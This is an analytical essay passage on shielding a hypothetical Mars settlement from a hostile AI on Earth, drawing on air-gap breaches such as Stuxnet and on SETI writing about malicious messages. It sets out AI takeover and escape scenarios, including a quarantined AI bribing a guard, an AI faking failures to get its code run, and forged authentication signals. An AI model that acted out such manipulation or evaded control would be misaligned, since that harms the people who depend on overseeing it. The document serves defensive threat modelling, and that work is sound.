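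## What does the record of air-gapped computers show?

An air-gapped computer network is the nearest thing on Earth to a settlement that has switched off its receivers. Armed forces, governments and nuclear plant operators have used such networks for decades, and attackers have got into some of them.

An air gap removes remote access, so an intruder abroad can't guess passwords or send commands to the machines behind it. But staff still carry files in and out on USB sticks, contractors service the equipment, and suppliers deliver new parts and software. An attacker has to get in through one of these people or deliveries. Somebody also has to bring in each security update by hand, so an isolated machine may run for years with known flaws.

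### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the best-documented case, was malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning tubes that separate the uranium useful for reactors and bombs from the rest. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges' motors in short bursts, weeks apart, and hid the changes from the operators. The program was only about 500 kilobytes, small enough to send over even a very slow link to Mars.

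*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) estimates the damage from international inspectors' reports. Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 of them, more than a tenth. Officials close to the inspectors said centrifuges of this type break at rates of up to 10% a year, so the plant seems to have lost about as many in a few months as it would in a bad year.

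Even so, the plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same period, though it stayed far below the machines' design capacity. In a follow-up two months later, the same analysts called the effect of the attack "significant" but found that Iran had gone on stockpiling enriched uranium, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). Natanz could absorb the loss because its designers had expected breakages and made centrifuges quick to replace, but a settlement might not be able to absorb similar damage to its air supply.

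Stuxnet probably broke the centrifuges, but this hasn't been proven. Albright and colleagues called it "a reasonable explanation", partly because motor speeds written into the code closely matched those of Iran's centrifuges. But they couldn't confirm that Natanz used the motor controllers that Stuxnet looked for, and they said a badly made batch of centrifuges might have failed together. Iran's president did admit that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges.

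Because the control systems at Natanz were offline, Albright and colleagues reasoned that Stuxnet must have arrived on a removable drive, perhaps carried in by employees who did not know it was infected. The security company Kaspersky later studied more than 2,000 Stuxnet files and identified the first five organisations infected, all of which worked on industrial control systems in Iran. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes an analysis which concludes that the attackers avoided the plant's own defences by infecting contractors who already had permission to go in.

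According to DutchNews' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024), the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant concluded instead that a Dutch engineer had released Stuxnet inside the complex in 2007. The newspaper investigated for two years and spoke to dozens of people, including 19 from the Dutch security services. The malware was probably in a water pump the engineer had installed, according to NL Times, and it is unclear whether he knew. In 2019 de Volkskrant had reported that the carrier was thought to be an Iranian engineer.

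Both accounts may be right, since Stuxnet existed in several versions and the infections Kaspersky traced began in 2009. But the pump story, if true, is more worrying for a settlement, because the staff could have banned every USB stick and still installed the malware themselves along with equipment they needed.

Stuxnet also went unrecognised for years. According to *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, somebody submitted an early version to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007. Specialists did not discover Stuxnet until June 2010, and they identified the 2007 file even later. McDonald and colleagues add that other versions exist that nobody has recovered.

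According to the nuclear-policy analyst Van Dine, Iran's centrifuges broke at unusually high rates through late 2009 and 2010, but it became clear only later that these were not ordinary mechanical failures. Albright and colleagues could not establish when the Iranians realised that they might be under attack.

A Belarusian antivirus company discovered Stuxnet, partly by luck, after it had spread far beyond its target. By the end of September 2010 the malware had infected more than 100,000 computers, about 60% of them in Iran. Kaspersky traced the worldwide outbreak to one organisation that the attackers had infected three times. Only the second of those infections, in March 2010, spread widely. If the attackers had kept the malware inside the target plant, outsiders might never have examined it.

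### Spying across the gap

Two years before that discovery, malware called Agent.BTZ entered United States military networks through a laptop attached to the network of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. It spread undetected to both classified and unclassified networks, and the Pentagon spent nearly a year removing it, according to a presentation by Guri (2018), an air-gap specialist at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. The Pentagon had far more specialists than any early settlement would have.

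The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known sets of tools built to attack air-gapped networks, which spanned 15 years. All of them used USB drives to move data across the gap, attacked Windows computers, and did some form of spying. At least one was also used for sabotage. Several had been active for many years before anyone exposed them.

Most of these tools worked without an accomplice. They first infected a computer with an internet connection, then reached the isolated network when somebody plugged a USB stick into that computer and carried it across. In the rarer cases where no online computer was involved, ESET concluded that the attackers must have had someone on site. A settlement could expect some people to bring in hostile software unknowingly and others to do it on purpose.

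About half of the tools could only send stolen data out. They could not receive new orders, so their makers had to decide in advance what the tools would do. Malware built that way would keep working after a settlement cut its links.

ESET's review of air-gap malware included only programs that carried information back to the attacker. This excludes the kind a settlement would have most reason to fear, a program that somebody brings in once and that does its damage without reporting back. The review is therefore good evidence about how spies get across air gaps, but much weaker evidence about how often saboteurs do.

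A 2024 ESET report describes a spy group called GoldenJackal, which attacked isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019 and at a government organisation in a European Union country from May 2022 to March 2024. The group built two separate sets of tools in five years, which ESET considered unusual given the work involved. ESET never found out how the attackers first got in. It had not publicly described the embassy tools before, so the first published account of that attack came about five years after it began.

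The same report contains the best evidence that air gaps work. Breaking into an isolated network takes far more resources than breaking into a connected one, and ESET found that only highly skilled, persistent groups had built tools for it. Such groups are typically backed by a government. An air gap therefore shuts out ordinary criminals, who make up most attackers on the internet.

The expense of breaching an air gap would not deter an AI that had overpowered Earth, because it would have more resources than any intelligence agency. But it would still need something or somebody to make the crossing to the settlement, and the settlers have some control over that.

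### Connections that people forget

Some owners wrongly believe their networks are isolated. Many computers have a built-in wireless card and can join a nearby network without a cable, so a proper air gap requires someone to remove the card or disable it permanently. Many systems that were once isolated now have an outside connection part of the time, because somebody wanted to monitor them from an office or update them more easily. Cars and thermostats have also gained outside connections.

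Each of these changes may be sensible when someone makes it, but whoever relies on the air gap years later may not know about any of them. A settlement could overlook many such connections. Its relay satellites, rovers and weather stations would all have receivers, and a manufacturer on Earth might add a radio to a machine so that its engineers could diagnose faults remotely. Before cutting its links, the settlement would need a list of everything that can receive a signal, and it would have to keep that list up to date.

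Researchers have also shown that malware can leak data without network equipment by making a computer give off patterns of sound, light, heat or radio waves that a nearby device picks up. Specialists call these covert channels. Guri and his colleagues have demonstrated many of them, but they assume that the attacker has already infected a machine inside the air gap and wants to get data out. In 2021 ESET knew of no publicly disclosed attack that had used a covert channel.

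Distance would protect a settlement from almost all of this. One of the longer-range demonstrations, which misused the short-range radio found in phones and payment cards, reached about 100 metres. A radio signal spreading freely through space weakens with the square of the distance, so one that was just detectable at 100 metres would arrive from Mars, even at its nearest, weaker by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{5.57 \times 10^{10}\ \text{m}}{100\ \text{m}}\right)^2 \approx 3 \times 10^{17}$$

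A dish with a million times the collecting area of a phone's antenna would make up only a factor of a million.

Covert channels could still matter inside the settlement. If the settlers air-gapped their life-support computers but put the machines that handle messages from Earth in the next room, the two sets of machines would again be a few metres apart. Moving them farther apart would be a cheap precaution.

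### How often air gaps fail

These cases don't show what share of air gaps keep intruders out. Breaches make the news, but an isolated network that goes 20 years without one doesn't, and its owners may prefer to keep its existence secret. Published cases alone therefore make air gaps seem weaker than they are.

Unnoticed breaches presumably also bias the record in the other direction, making air gaps seem stronger than they are. Security companies find new malware mainly through reports that their products send back from customers' computers, and isolated computers send none. ESET calls this a significant blind spot.

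A little algebra shows how much these two unknowns matter. Suppose that capable attackers target $N$ isolated systems and get into a fraction $f$ of them, and that investigators discover and publish a fraction $d$ of those breaches. The number of published breaches is then $k = Nfd$, so the failure rate is

$$f = \frac{k}{Nd}$$

A hypothetical 20 published breaches would mean 40 actual breaches if investigators found half of them. Air gaps would then have failed 0.4% of the time if attackers targeted 10,000 systems, but every time if they targeted only 40. The published record fits both cases equally well because it gives only $k$, the number of published breaches. It proves that air gaps can fail against determined attackers and shows how they failed, but it gives no value for $q$, the chance that a settlement's isolation fails.

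Four of the 17 sets of tools in the ESET review came to light in 2020. SecurityWeek's report treated this as proof that attackers were growing more interested in isolated networks, which may be true, but investigators could equally have become better at finding the tools.

The same gap in the evidence affects the case for disconnecting more systems. AI systems that can find and exploit security flaws have added a new argument for doing so. In *The Galactica option*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) asks whether the best defence against such AI might often be to "just disconnect it". The title alludes to the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which an old warship survives an attack by machines because its computers are not networked. Sloan thinks many things went online only because they could, and that for electricity substations, refrigerators and cars the danger now clearly outweighs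 the benefit.

Sloan acknowledges that disconnection isn't foolproof and cites Stuxnet, though he places the attack at Fordo, another Iranian enrichment plant, instead of Natanz. He estimates, without giving a source, that an air gap improves a system's basic security about a thousandfold. Nobody could work out that figure from the published record without knowing how many isolated systems attackers have tried and failed to enter.

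His argument is stronger without the number. Software that attacks thousands of machines at once is a serious danger to any machine it can reach, but an attacker has to send a person or an object to a disconnected substation, however clever the software becomes. Disconnection works best for things that need little from outside, so it suits a refrigerator much better than a town on Mars.

### From the air gap to the settlement

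Most of the weak points of an air-gapped network have a counterpart in a settlement that has cut its radio links but still accepts ships:

| Air-gapped network on Earth | Settlement on Mars |
|---|---|
| USB stick that staff carry between computers | Cargo ship, with every device aboard |
| Contractor with permission to enter | Visiting specialist or newly arrived settler |
| New equipment with malware already inside | Imported pump, medical scanner or control board |
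| Forgotten wireless card | Rover or relay satellite that still accepts signals from Earth |
| Covert channel to a device nearby | Nothing comparable across interplanetary distance |

Some of the usual defences also apply to settlements. When ESET (2021) announced its review, it advised owners of isolated networks to remove or disable USB ports where possible, clean each drive before use, stop programs from running directly off a drive, and check the isolated machines regularly. It added that air-gapping is "not a silver bullet" against outdated systems and careless habits. A settlement could unload every ship at a single dock, keep new equipment away from life support until somebody has tested it, and wipe and reload any computer it can. It could also use one-way links, which some isolated networks use to let data flow in only one direction.

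Ships come far less often than USB sticks, which seems to favour the settlement. If each crossing has a probability $s$ of bringing in something harmful, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of $m$ crossings does so is

$$1 - (1 - s)^m$$

Let $s$ be 0.1%, again only for illustration. An office where someone plugs in one USB stick a day makes 3,650 crossings in ten years, and its risk is about 97%. A settlement that receives five ships in those ten years has a risk of 0.5% if each ship counts as one crossing. But it is more accurate to count each device on board that contains software. If each ship carries 1,000 of them, there are 5,000 crossings, and the risk is over 99%. Infrequent arrivals help only if the settlers use the months between ships to inspect what the last one brought, or if they import very little that contains a computer.

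A settlement that refused ships as well as communications would be more isolated than any network in these cases. In every breach whose route investigators have traced, something or somebody crossed the gap, so a settlement that let nothing cross would stop new infections of this kind, though it would still have whatever was already inside. Nobody knows how an organisation fares under such strict isolation, because even the most secretive ones on Earth keep receiving staff, supplies and spare parts.

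Air-gapped networks are also a poor comparison because they are workplace tools, while a settlement is a whole society. The people who use such a network are trained and follow rules at work, then go home to their phones and the news. A manager can ban USB sticks from one room and dismiss anyone who brings one in. In a settlement, the rules would have to cover everybody, including children, the sick and people who never agreed to them, and there would be nowhere to send someone who broke them. Settlers wouldn't carry drives between home and an isolated workplace every day, as employees at Natanz may have done, but everything they wanted from the rest of humanity, from a new medicine to a letter from a sister, would have to cross the gap.

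The other difference is that nobody outside could help. Iran learned much of what is now public about Stuxnet from foreigners. A company in Belarus found it, and specialists at Symantec in the United States and Kaspersky in Russia spent months and years analyzing it. They could do so because copies had spread beyond the target, which gave them thousands of infected computers to compare. A settlement that had cut its links would have to rely on its own few specialists, who could examine only its own machines. To ask Earth for advice, it would have to reopen the link, and it couldn't be sure who was answering.

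## How much contact could a settlement safely keep?

Most settlers would want to keep some letters, films and medical papers from Earth if they could do so without much danger. How much they could keep depends on whether anyone can make a message from a hostile sender safe to read. The people who have thought most about this are a few writers on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), in which astronomers look for radio signals from other civilisations. These writers have asked what would happen if a signal came from senders who meant harm. Nobody has ever received such a signal, so their work relies on argument and some arithmetic, but the problem they address is much like the settlement's.

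### Can anyone make a message safe?

In *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004), Carrigan, a particle physicist at Fermilab in the United States, compared harmful alien signals to biological contamination from space, which scientists consider a remote but real possibility. He wanted astronomers to decontaminate signals before using them. According to the SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005), he had in mind something like the precautions taken with the first moon rocks in 1969. Researchers would study a signal only on isolated computers, and he wanted this protection in place before any real signal arrived.

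Carrigan returned to the subject in a 2006 paper. Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) quotes him as saying that a message could easily be too large for its purpose to be apparent. Nobody can read several gigabytes and form a view of the sender as they could with a letter.

Many specialists were unimpressed by the SETI-hacker hypothesis. Schneier, in *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat*, called it the most bizarre example yet of a danger that belongs in a film. Leech, a Canadian computer security specialist, analysed it in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis* by considering a common flaw called a buffer overflow. A program with this flaw sets aside a fixed amount of memory for incoming data but fails to check that the data fit. Data that are too long spill into neighbouring memory and may overwrite the address from which the program will continue. An attacker who chooses the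 new address can send the program to instructions hidden in the data.

To do this, the attacker has to know how the program arranges its memory and which address to write. Leech guessed that there were about $10^8$ possible arrangements and $10^9$ possible addresses, so aliens who knew neither would have one chance in $10^{17}$ per attempt. Sending every combination at 10 kilobytes per second would take roughly 80 million years. The aliens would also have to write a working program for a kind of processor they had never seen, and Leech estimated that guessing one by chance was far less likely than guessing the right arrangement and address.

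Hippke and Learned (2018) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* because they consider messages that people choose to process. They do not object to simple messages, such as a picture sent as a string of black and white dots, and they mention a test message of 1,902,341 bits that worked this way. Someone could print such a message and study it on paper, so any harm would come from its meaning. A short threat might cause panic, and a longer text might demoralise its readers.

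Complex messages have to be read on a computer, and Hippke and Learned argue that reading them can amount to running the sender's code. Their example is TeX, which mathematicians use to typeset equations. TeX files look like text with formatting marks, but they can contain programs because TeX is a complete programming language. Compressed messages pose a similar problem because they have to include instructions for decompressing them, and those instructions are also a program. Decompression might take billions of steps, too many to do by hand.

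Running a stranger's program isn't necessarily dangerous, since a program that can only print marks on a page cannot open an airlock. Hippke and Learned say little about this, but they are right that inspection can't give certainty. Mathematicians proved decades ago that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever do some particular thing. An inspector can therefore show that many individual programs are safe, but can't promise to do so for every program that arrives. A settlement can avoid this problem by refusing any format that can express a program.

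Hippke and Learned then consider quarantining a message that contains an alien AI. They suppose that a government runs the AI on a computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it by remote control. The researchers have to talk to the AI, because otherwise there would be no point in running it. It offers them a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing capacity. Once they accept an attractive offer like this, there is no obvious point at which to stop trading. The AI might also tell a guard whose daughter is dying that it can save her in return for a small favor, and the guard might then not want to use the bombs, even though they would work.

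This is a thought experiment, and the earlier work on confining AI that Hippke and Learned rely on is also largely argument. The persuasion experiments described earlier make the scenario somewhat more plausible, although no participant in them had a daughter at risk. Michael Garrett, the radio astronomer who expects AI to arrive before a self-sustaining settlement, takes a similar view. In *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (Cooper, 2026), he says that researchers might be able to study a download in quarantine, with no outside network, but that some risk of an outside connection would probably always remain.

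Hippke and Learned argue that nobody can decontaminate a complex message with certainty, but they still "strongly encourage" people to read one because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. Only somebody who wanted to take no risk at all would have to destroy the message.

Turchin is much more cautious in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*. He thinks a hostile message would probably include bait to get people to run the program themselves, so the aliens would not have to break into anything. The senders might offer to solve our medical and energy problems, promise power over rivals, or warn of a common enemy. He proposes that nobody run any program or build any device described in an alien message. Applied to messages from Earth, this rule would block software updates and drawings for spare parts along with everything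 dangerous.

Each kind of bait would work on Mars with little change. Turchin also describes a case where taking the bait would be reasonable. If humanity had a 1% chance of surviving without help and a 50% chance if it ran an alien AI, running the AI would make survival 50 times more likely. Settlers with a failing air plant could face that choice. An AI could give them a good reason to run its repair program by causing the failure, or merely by convincing them that one was coming.

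### How small risks add up

Hippke and Learned say that an imprisoned AI with any chance of escaping in each period will eventually escape. The formula used earlier for cargo, $1 - (1 - s)^m$, also applies to messages, where $s$ is now the chance that a single message does serious harm and $m$ is the number of messages. If $s = 0.1\%$, a single message looks fairly safe, but with 1,000 messages there is a 63% chance that at least one does serious harm.

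Suppose 1,000 settlers each receive one message a day for 50 years, about 18 million messages in all, and want to keep the total risk below 1%. The risk per message then has to be less than about one in 1.8 billion. They could never confirm by testing that their precautions were that good, because to be 95% confident they would have to send more than five billion realistic attacks through their defences without a single failure.

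Eventual failure is somewhat less certain than Hippke and Learned suggest, because their argument assumes that the risk per period doesn't keep shrinking. If the risk were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total risk would stay below 2% forever. Settlers could in principle achieve this by improving their defences every year, though the sender would presumably improve too.

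The sum also counts every message towards $m$, but it should count only those sent after a hostile AI has gained control of the sender or of something the sender relies on. Earlier messages carry none of this risk, so if the settlers knew when the AI had gained control, they could read everything sent before then and ignore the rest.

### Earth as the sender

Unlike an alien civilisation, Earth shares languages with a settlement and can agree on file formats with it in advance. The settlement could therefore unpack files with its own program and delete any that didn't fit, so it would never have to run unpacking instructions from a stranger. It could also insist on plain text, pictures and music in simple formats, with no code, which is what Hippke and Learned recommend humanity send to aliens.

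But the settlement would lack the obscurity that protected Leech's astronomers. Leech explains that hackers on Earth learn how a program arranges its memory by reading its source code or taking a copy apart. An AI on Earth could do the same with every program the settlers had brought, and it could test an attack on a replica of their computers until it worked. Instead of facing Leech's $10^{17}$ combinations, it would have to guess only the few things that the settlement's computers choose at random. Some Linux systems, for instance, vary the starting position of one area of memory over about eight million addresses. A blind attacker would need millions of attempts, most of which would crash the program and reveal the attack, but attackers sometimes find ways around this randomization.

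In a Gizmodo article, the SETI researcher Siemion argued that aliens who knew our computers well enough to attack them would do better to go after the world's satellite ground stations and mobile phones, which are always receiving signals. A settlement on Mars would have far fewer receivers, so its main antenna would be the obvious target.

A hostile AI on Earth would also know about the settlers reading its messages. It could have their medical records, their old letters and the names of their children, whereas aliens sending a message would have to guess what humans want.

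The advice to read the message anyway does not carry over automatically either, because it depends on how likely the sender is to be hostile. Let $h$ be that probability, $s$ the chance that a hostile message succeeds in destroying the settlement, $B$ the benefit of an honest message and $L$ the loss if the settlement is destroyed. Reading is worthwhile when

$$(1 - h)\,B > h\,s\,L$$

If $h$ is 0.1% and $s$ is 10%, the message is worth reading when its benefit is more than about a ten-thousandth of the loss, or roughly one life in a settlement of 10,000 people. A surgeon's advice in an emergency might meet that threshold, but a film would not. If the chance that Earth had fallen rose to 50%, the message would have to be worth about 1,000 lives. These numbers are invented, but they show why Hippke and Learned can reasonably recommend reading a message from an unknown civilisation, even though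 settlers who suspected that an AI controlled Earth should delete one from home.

### Checking what comes in

Armed forces and governments use gateways called cross domain solutions to pass data from less trusted networks into ones they otherwise keep isolated. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) recommends blocking everything by default and letting through only data that match rules set in advance. Antivirus software, by contrast, usually lets files through unless it recognises something bad, so it is little use against an attack nobody has seen before.

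One way to apply such rules is to have software convert each incoming file into a different form and a separate chip check the result before passing it on. Tutin, whose company Glasswall sells such gateways, attributes this approach to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In a settlement, the software could turn a message into a bare string of characters, removing fonts, links and anything else attached to it. The chip would pass the string only if every character was a letter, a digit or a punctuation mark.

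The safest receiver might be something like an old teleprinter, which prints one character for each incoming code and has no memory in which a program could run. A printed message could still contain lies or persuade people, but it couldn't infect anything unless somebody typed instructions from it into a computer. Leech remarks that a properly written program cannot be attacked through its data. Such a program is hard to write for a video player, which has to handle a very complicated format, and much easier for a machine that prints characters.

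Short fixed-format messages go further, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre lists them among the typical uses of these gateways. Imagine a daily report with 20 fields, each containing a number from 0 to 99. However cleverly an attacker chose the numbers, the whole report could carry only

$$20 \times \log_2 100 \approx 133 \text{ bits}$$

Sending a malicious program the size of Stuxnet, about four million bits, would take some 30,000 daily reports, or 82 years, and someone on Mars would have to put the pieces together. The format also leaves almost no room for persuasion, but the reports could still contain lies. If one field warned of solar storms, a false number could keep people indoors for no reason or leave them outside in dangerous radiation. The settlers should therefore use such reports only for information that they can check with their own instruments or that would do little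 harm if wrong.

Pictures are harder to make safe than numbers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data inside other data, so a gateway that handles complex files can reduce the flow of hidden data but is unlikely to stop it. A colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 dots contains three million brightness values. Changing each by the smallest possible step could hide 375 kilobytes, not much less than the size of Stuxnet, without any visible difference. Adding a little random noise to every incoming picture would destroy most of this hidden data. The agency was mainly worried about secrets leaking out. Hidden data coming in would do nothing unless something in the settlement was already looking for it, such as a compromised machine that arrived years earlier.

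The gateway might be the weak point. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists, among other dangers, outsiders who tamper with a gateway during its design, manufacture or delivery, and insiders who have been tricked. Settlers who bought their gateway from Earth would be relying on the supplier they were trying to guard against. They would do better to build their own, which is another reason to keep it simple. They would also want it to fail shut, so that a broken part stopped all messages instead of letting them all through.

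### Why the direction of a one-way link matters

A simple one-way link uses an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. Because the sensor can't emit light and the source can't detect it, no software at either end can send anything back. NIST, the American standards institute, specifies in its glossary that the hardware of a *unidirectional gateway* must be physically unable to return any information to the source.

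Ordinary network software doesn't work over a one-way link because it waits for confirmation that each piece of data has arrived. Software on each side therefore has to simulate the other end of the connection. Since the sender can't detect losses, it repeats the data or adds extra bits that let the receiver repair errors. Links to Mars already need some of these techniques because of the delay.

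A one-way link protects different things depending on its direction. An intelligence agency may let data into a secret network but not out, to keep its secrets inside. A power station may do the reverse, sending readings out to its engineers while accepting nothing that could interfere with its turbines. The New Zealand intelligence agency GCSB says that one-way devices force incoming and outgoing data onto separate paths, which makes it much harder for an attacker to break in and carry information out by the same route. This hinders spies but not saboteurs, who can do damage without getting any information out, as Stuxnet showed.

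A settlement that only received messages would keep its secrets from Earth but would still accept whatever Earth sent. Attacks would be harder to refine, because an attacker who gets no reply can't see which attempts have failed and adjust the next one. This helps most against an attacker who doesn't know the settlement's systems, but an AI on Earth could know them very well.

A settlement that only sent messages would be far safer, because it would have no receiver through which anything could enter. It could still send Earth scientific results, greetings or a call for help, but the settlers would never know whether anyone was listening. A hostile AI would also learn how many settlers there were, what equipment they had and what was going wrong with it, and could use that knowledge in anything it sent by ship.

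One-way links would probably be most useful inside the settlement. The machines that run the air supply could send their readings to the rest of the network through a link that let nothing in. An attacker who used a message from Earth to take over the computers in the mail room would then have no electronic path to the air supply, and would need a person to carry something across. GCSB's *Diodes* advises users of such links to watch how much data crosses them, since a sudden change can be a sign of an attack.

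### Comparing the arrangements

The table shows how six arrangements fare against the routes of harm described earlier. The entries are judgements, since nobody has tested any of these arrangements on a settlement. The first five rows apply only if no ships land, and the last applies only if the radios are off.

| Arrangement | Copy of a large AI model | Harmful code or commands | Persuasion | AI or equipment already in the settlement |
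|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total silence | Stops it | Stops them | Stops it | Cuts off new orders, but not harm planned in advance |
| Sending only | Stops it | Stops them | Stops it | As for total silence, but it could pass information to Earth |
| Receiving only | Little protection | Little protection | Prevents conversation, but letters get through | New orders still arrive |
| Short fixed-format messages | Stops it in practice | Stops nearly all, but false data get through | Leaves very little room for it | A few bits could still carry an order |
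| Delayed and inspected messages | Stops it if there is a cap on size | Catches known types and some new ones | Gives readers time to think | New orders arrive late, if inspectors miss them |
| Cargo quarantine | Depends on finding every storage device | Catches some | No protection if passengers land | Limits what is added, not what is there |

A settlement that sends messages but receives none is as well protected against anything new as one that stays silent, but neither can get any help from Earth. Accepting only fixed-format messages would be nearly as safe and would still let a settlement receive a short list of facts. The next step, accepting free text, pictures and software, would reduce safety the most, but it would also add most of the value of contact.

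Delaying messages works only if the danger becomes known while they are waiting. Say it takes $\tau$ months on average for people to discover that something has corrupted Earth's messages, and that the chance of discovery is the same every month. If the settlers hold each message for $D$ months, they catch a share of the bad ones equal to

$$1 - e^{-D/\tau}$$

The SolarWinds updates went undiscovered for about eight months. With $\tau = 8$, holding messages for one month would catch only about 12% of the bad ones, while holding them for two years would catch 95%. One case is a poor basis for an average, and a capable AI might stay hidden much longer. Still, these figures suggest holding some kinds of messages longer than others. Settlers could hold a software update for two years without much trouble if the old version worked. Medical advice for a currently ill patient can't wait, so it would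 have to come as text that a doctor reads and judges.

Carrigan's comparison with moon rocks fits cargo better than it fits radio signals, but it also shows a weakness of quarantine. Scientists could expose plants and animals to moon dust and see whether they fell ill. Microbes can't detect a test and delay their effects, but a control board with hidden instructions could work perfectly for as long as inspectors watched it. Quarantine would be most useful for cargo that the settlers could take apart, such as plain metal, seeds and chemicals, and least useful for the chips they would find hardest to make themselves.

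### Staying connected until a warning comes

A settlement might avoid most of these sacrifices by staying connected while Earth seemed normal and cutting its links at the first warning of danger. Operators of essential services on Earth are starting to plan for something similar. In January 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and partners in several other countries issued guidance on connecting the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and power stations. Its last principle is to establish an isolation plan, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), one of the partners, explains as planning for systems that may have to be disconnected. Rockwell Automation, a maker of such control equipment, describes it as deciding on ways to "sever the link" in a crisis without compromising safety, and testing them beforehand.

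A power company expects to learn of an attack from its own monitoring or from a government that it trusts. A settlement would probably learn of one from Earth, by radio. Suppose an AI sends an attack at time 0 and the signal takes $d$ minutes to arrive. People on Earth notice after $\delta$ minutes and send a warning, which arrives at $d + \delta$. If the settlers need another $\rho$ minutes to switch off their receivers, they are exposed for

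$$(d + \delta + \rho) - d = \delta + \rho$$

A settlement near Neptune would be exposed for as long as one on Mars, because a warning takes as long to arrive as an attack. If people on Earth noticed the attack after six hours and the settlers acted within one hour of the warning, a 1 Mbit/s link would let in about three gigabytes over those seven hours. That is only 0.3% of the size of the largest AI model considered earlier, but enough for some 6,000 copies of Stuxnet.

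The settlers could close this gap by holding messages unopened for longer than $\delta + \rho$. They could then delete everything that had arrived since the attack began. Only the warning would need to bypass the delay, and it can be a very short message in a fixed format.

The greater difficulty is that the settlement may get no warning. An AI that took power gradually, spreading through companies and governments over several years, might leave nothing for a distant observer to notice. Its messages to the settlement would look ordinary, since it would gain nothing by alarming the settlers. The people responsible for warning them might also be the first it deceived or removed.

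Settlers could therefore rely on a daily "all is well" signal from trusted people on Earth instead of a warning, and cut the settlement's links whenever the signal failed to arrive. Silencing those people would then trigger the cutoff, so an attacker would have to forge the signal to keep the links open.

Authentication makes forgery hard for an outsider. The sender signs each message with a secret key, as a software publisher does, and includes the date so that nobody can pass off a recording of an old message as new. The Australian Cyber Security Centre defines authenticity as the assurance that the identity of a user, process or device is known and verified. This definition covers only identity. The signer may be an AI that has stolen the key, or a person whom the AI has threatened or fooled into believing that all is well.

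Dividing the key among several people helps somewhat. If any three of five keyholders have to sign, and each independently has a 20% chance of falling under an attacker's control, the chance that the attacker controls at least three is about 6%. Requiring all five would make forgery harder, but one sick or absent keyholder could then cut off the settlement. The keyholders could also agree on a secret variation to use if someone forced them to sign. These protections assume that the attacker doesn't reach all the keyholders together. An AI that controlled Earth would be a common cause in the sense used earlier, so having five keyholders would be little safer than having one.

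The settlers could look for signs that don't depend on keys. A large enough telescope might show them whether the lights of Earth's cities had changed, and those lights would be hard to forge. But this would reveal only an enormous disaster, since a quiet takeover could leave the lights on.

False warnings are also a danger. An AI that couldn't get into a settlement might still forge an alarm to make the settlers isolate themselves and perhaps die without support from Earth. The settlers might also isolate themselves because the daily signal stopped for an innocent reason. A failed relay satellite would stop it, and so would the Sun at every conjunction, though the settlers know those dates and could allow for them. If they also waited for, say, three missed signals before acting, they would have fewer false alarms but would give an attacker up to three more days.

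Permanent isolation avoids both kinds of mistake. There is no alarm to miss and none to ring by accident. But if Earth stays safe, the settlers pay for their isolation every year and get nothing for it. To see the trade-off in numbers, suppose that the chance of a hostile takeover on Earth is 0.2% a year, which comes to about 10% over 50 years:

| Plan | Chance that a takeover comes and the settlers miss it | False alarms expected in 50 years |
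|---|---|---|
| Permanent isolation | 0% | None, but 50 years without contact |
| Cautious trigger: notices 40% of takeovers in time, 2% chance of a false alarm each year | 5.7% | 1 |
| Sensitive trigger: notices 80% of takeovers in time, 20% chance of a false alarm each year | 1.9% | 10 |

All these rates are invented, and the figure for permanent isolation assumes that the isolation began before any takeover and holds. Most alarms would be false with either trigger. With the cautious trigger, only about one alarm in 26 would be real, because takeovers are much rarer than mistakes.

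Cutting contact over a false alarm would be tolerable if the settlers could easily restore it, but they would first have to learn that the alarm was false. Any message from Earth telling them so might come from an AI or someone working for one, and the more reassuring it was, the more suspicious they should be. Believing it would defeat the purpose of the cut-off, but if they rejected every such message, one broken satellite could leave them permanently isolated. They could agree in advance on what evidence would persuade them to reconnect, but an AI could supply that evidence if people on Earth knew what it was.

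Cutting the links in stages would therefore make sense. At the first sign of trouble, the settlement could stop accepting software and cargo but keep reading text. If the signs got worse, it could restrict contact to fixed-format messages, and it would cut all contact only on very strong evidence. The first trigger could be sensitive, because a false alarm at that stage would only delay updates by a few months. The settlers could also use each solar conjunction as a drill, closing every link for the two or three weeks when commands from Earth would be unreliable anyway. If anything stopped working because it depended on Earth, they could fix it while Earth was still there to help.

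## Would the inhabitants keep to the isolation?

The people running a settlement could switch off its main antenna in minutes, but keeping it isolated would require everyone else's cooperation, because a single private receiver, smuggled storage device or dissenting group could reopen the link. Rendall conceded that the controls would probably leak. The severity of the leaks would depend on how easily settlers could break the ban, how many wanted to, and what the authorities were willing to do to stop them.

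### Listening to Earth in private

A receiver on Mars can take in data at roughly

$$R = \frac{P\,G\,A}{4\pi d^2 \, k\,T\,\beta}$$

bits per second. Here $P$ is the transmitter's power, $G$ the factor by which its dish concentrates that power towards Mars, $A$ the effective area of the receiving antenna and $d$ the distance. The receiver's own noise is $kT$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ a temperature, and $\beta$ is how far each bit's energy has to exceed that noise.

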